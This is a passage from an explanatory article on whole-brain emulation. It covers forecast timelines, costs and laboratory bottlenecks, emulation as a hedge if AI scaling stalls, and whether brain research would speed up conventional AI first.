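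His dates depend on researchers learning to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, and on the cost of mapping a human brain falling below the $100 billion he estimates for current equipment. The dates are for simulating a generic brain, not a copy of a specific person's.

Schons doubts that AI will bring these dates forward by much. Emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many of them are laboratory work, which can go only as fast as the chemical reactions involved. Much of the necessary skill also comes from years of hands-on practice.

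A third forecast, from 2026, expects AGI within 20 years and probably within ten, so emulation would come afterwards. It then asks how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and quickly led to AI far more capable than people. Software could then do all the proofreading and design all the experiments, but the physical work would remain:

1. Researchers would need to learn how each type of neuron changes with experience. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and reading out their molecules destroys them. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary.
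2. They would need to scan and emulate at least one mouse, and probably several, to check that the scan captures everything important. Even a fast cycle of building and testing might take two months.
3. They would then have to scan a human brain. With expansion microscopy, finishing in a year might take 16,000 microscopes of a kind that doesn't yet exist. Finishing in three months would take four times as many.

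The steps have to happen largely in order. They would take about six months if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year is more likely. The estimate is more convincing as a minimum than as a prediction, because a single missing molecule could force the project to start over. It also assumes that even a very capable AI couldn't invent a much faster way to scan a brain. Schons's doubts about laboratory work also apply, and if he is right, the delay could be much longer.

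An emulation that arrived after AGI would struggle to compete with it. Running the emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or 100 to 400 times the pay of an expert who earns $200 an hour. The same chips could run hundreds or thousands of copies of a large language model. Developers might train a cheaper network to imitate the emulation, but to capture how a person changes over years, they might first have to run the emulation for years. Emulation would make sense mainly for purposes that require a human mind, such as continuing a particular person's life or testing a psychiatric treatment without risk to a patient.

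### Emulation as a hedge

Those forecasts assume that AI keeps improving. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, asks what happens if it doesn't. Koene builds on an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected the effective computing behind AI to grow about ten-billion-fold during the 2020s. Much of that growth can happen only once. Companies can raise their spending on a model from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, but a $1 trillion computing cluster is about the most anyone could afford. After that, budgets can grow only as fast as the economy.

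Koene argues that scaling may stop being worth its cost before it produces AGI, and that progress would then depend on new ideas. Those ideas may have to come from the brain, so it makes sense to start looking there now. Koene favours emulating whole brains over studying one region at a time because intelligence may depend on how the methods of different regions work together. A detailed emulation would also let researchers follow a single thought from beginning to end.

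Progress in trained AI models shows no sign of stalling so far. OpenAI has published the prediction error of 13 of its models on unseen computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If Kaplan is right about the importance of better algorithms, new ideas have not run out either, and few of them came from brain research.

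Brain simulation is therefore a less attractive hedge than it was in 2024, but it still has some value. Models could keep getting better at predicting text and code without learning continually, and a measure of prediction wouldn't reveal the problem. In that case, brain research might supply the missing idea, but a project could stop once it had that idea, long before it had a working emulation.

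### Would ordinary AI benefit first?

One argument against emulation research is that it would speed up ordinary AI first. An emulation needs accurate neuron models, learning rules, wiring and chemistry, and researchers will probably work these out at different times. AI engineers can add a good learning rule to networks that already work as soon as someone publishes it, while anyone building an emulation still has to wait for the other parts. People who hoped to use emulations as a safer alternative might therefore make the more dangerous technology arrive sooner.

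Filling gaps with machine learning could make this more likely. If researchers don't know how a set of neurons behaves, they can train that part of the model until the whole model performs well. Training a model to be useful is easier than making it match a particular biological mechanism, so the result may become more capable without becoming more human. In a small example of this, the trained fly model learned to walk while treating glutamate as excitatory.

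History suggests that the effect has been modest. The first artificial neurons came from ideas about the brain, and studies of the visual cortex inspired the networks that later recognised photographs. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, owes little to neuroscience. Suppose brain research accounts for 3% of AI progress, and a $100 million emulation project makes up 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of brain research. The project then contributes

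0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.2%

of a year's AI progress, or less than a day. Both percentages are guesses, and an average like this could badly underestimate a single important discovery.

The risk also depends on what researchers study. A map of the brain's wiring doesn't show how synapses learn, so it gives AI engineers little they can use directly. A general learning rule would be much more useful to them, and Flourish has raised money to look for something close to that. If the company succeeds, its AI could learn as people do without containing a copy of anyone's brain.
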